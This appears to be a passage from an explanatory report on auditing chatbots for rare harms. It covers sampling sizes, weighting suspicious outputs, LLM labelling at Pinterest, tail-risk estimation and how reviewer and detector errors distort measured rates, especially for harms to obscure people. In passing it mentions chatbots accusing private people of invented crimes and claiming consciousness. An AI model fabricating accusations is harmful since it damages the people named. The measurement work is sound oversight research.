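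A model trained only on reports barely predicted what inspectors would find, with a correlation of 0.10. Adding past inspections raised the correlation to 0.53. But the reports-only model was better at predicting future reports, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24. A company that judges models of harm by how well they predict flags could therefore choose one that is worse at predicting harm.

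The inspections also showed that, in equally bad conditions, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents sent more reports. Reports about rats were still informative, though the team needed some inspections to know that. When the team removed most of the inspections, the combined model remained accurate about rats, whereas a model that used only inspections did little better than guessing.

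*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's daily random audits, in which an AI model judges whether each sampled item breaks a rule. The results correlate only weakly with the number of user reports that Pinterest has confirmed. The team points out that people under-report many harms, and that some don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. The paper gives no figure for the correlation and doesn't break down any results by the fame of the target.

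A company would have to change Pinterest's measure before using it to study popularity skew. The measure estimates the share of *views* that go to harmful content, so a harmful post that 200 people see counts 100 times as much as one that two people see. That is reasonable for measuring what users experience, but it makes the result depend on exposure. To count harms to targets, the company would have to weight each post or answer equally, however many people saw it.

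### What it costs to find rare harms

The main obstacle is the number of outputs that someone has to check. For a rare harm, a standard approximation that Dobi and colleagues also use gives:

sample size ≈ 3.84 / (margin² × harm rate)

To estimate the harm rate to within 20% of its true value with 95% confidence, reviewers need a sample that contains about 96 harmful outputs, however many harmless ones they have to read to find them.

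| Harm rate | Sample for a 50% margin | Sample for a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million |

Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 answers, and a reviewer takes a minute per answer and costs $30 an hour. Measuring the harm's rate to within 20% then takes 16,000 hours and costs $480,000. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with AI cuts the cost by about 95%, which would reduce this to $24,000. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three types of violation.

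Those figures are for one group. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers concern that group, a random sample would need 96 million answers to include 960,000 about it. A company could avoid most of that work by sorting answers by the group they concern, then sampling at random within each group.

Another way to save money is to check suspicious outputs more often and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million answers as suspicious. Reviewers check 1,000 of these, so each stands for ten answers, and 1,000 of the other 990,000, so each stands for 990. They find 50 harmful answers among the suspicious ones and one among the rest. The estimated total is 50 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 1,490.

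At Pinterest, this kind of weighting raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The correction keeps the estimate right on average, even if the classifier is poor. But in the example, one discovery among the unsuspicious answers counts for almost twice as much as the 50 other discoveries combined. Without it, the estimate would have been 500, and with a second one it would have been 2,480. If the classifier tends to miss harms to obscure people, those harms will be among the unsuspicious answers, so the audit will be least precise about the people whom flags and classifiers already miss.

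Companies can also test a chatbot without waiting for users to run into a problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for prompts that produce a harmful answer only once in 10,000 or more attempts. The method generates answers with a less safe model, which produces harmful ones more often, and then adjusts for how likely the original model was to give them. A company might use it to compare the risk of a harmful answer when the same question is asked about well-known and unknown people. The company would still need real conversations to learn how often users ask such questions.

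### When the reviewers are wrong

When harms are rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can also greatly distort the measured rate of harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the AI reviewer catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones. More than half of the answers it marks will be harmless, and the measured rate will be nearly double the true one. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, about 11 out of 12 marked answers will be harmless.

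A company can correct for this if it knows the reviewer's error rates:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of harms caught − false alarm rate)

But a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can throw off the correction. With one harm in 10,000, a company that thought the rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1% would estimate twice as many harms as there really were. Pinterest therefore sends a random subset of its sample to human reviewers to track the AI model's mistakes.

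AI detectors can give very different results on the same conversations. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) applied four detectors of psychological risk factors, such as a chatbot's claims to be conscious, to 10,066 replies from randomly chosen conversations in the WildChat collection. One detector marked 0.4% of the replies and another marked 3.8%. A company could therefore report a problem as rare or fairly common depending on which detector it chose.

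Errors that differ between groups are the most serious for popularity skew. If reviewers recognise 90% of false claims about famous people but only 30% of those about unknown people, auditors will find three times as many harms to famous people even when both groups are equally harmed. The company would have to measure the error rates for each group separately, but human reviewers may not know the truth about a private person either. Reviewers could instead check for something they can judge from the conversation, such as whether the chatbot accused a named private person of a crime without citing a source. That would catch the invented fraud conviction, along with some accusations that happen to be true.
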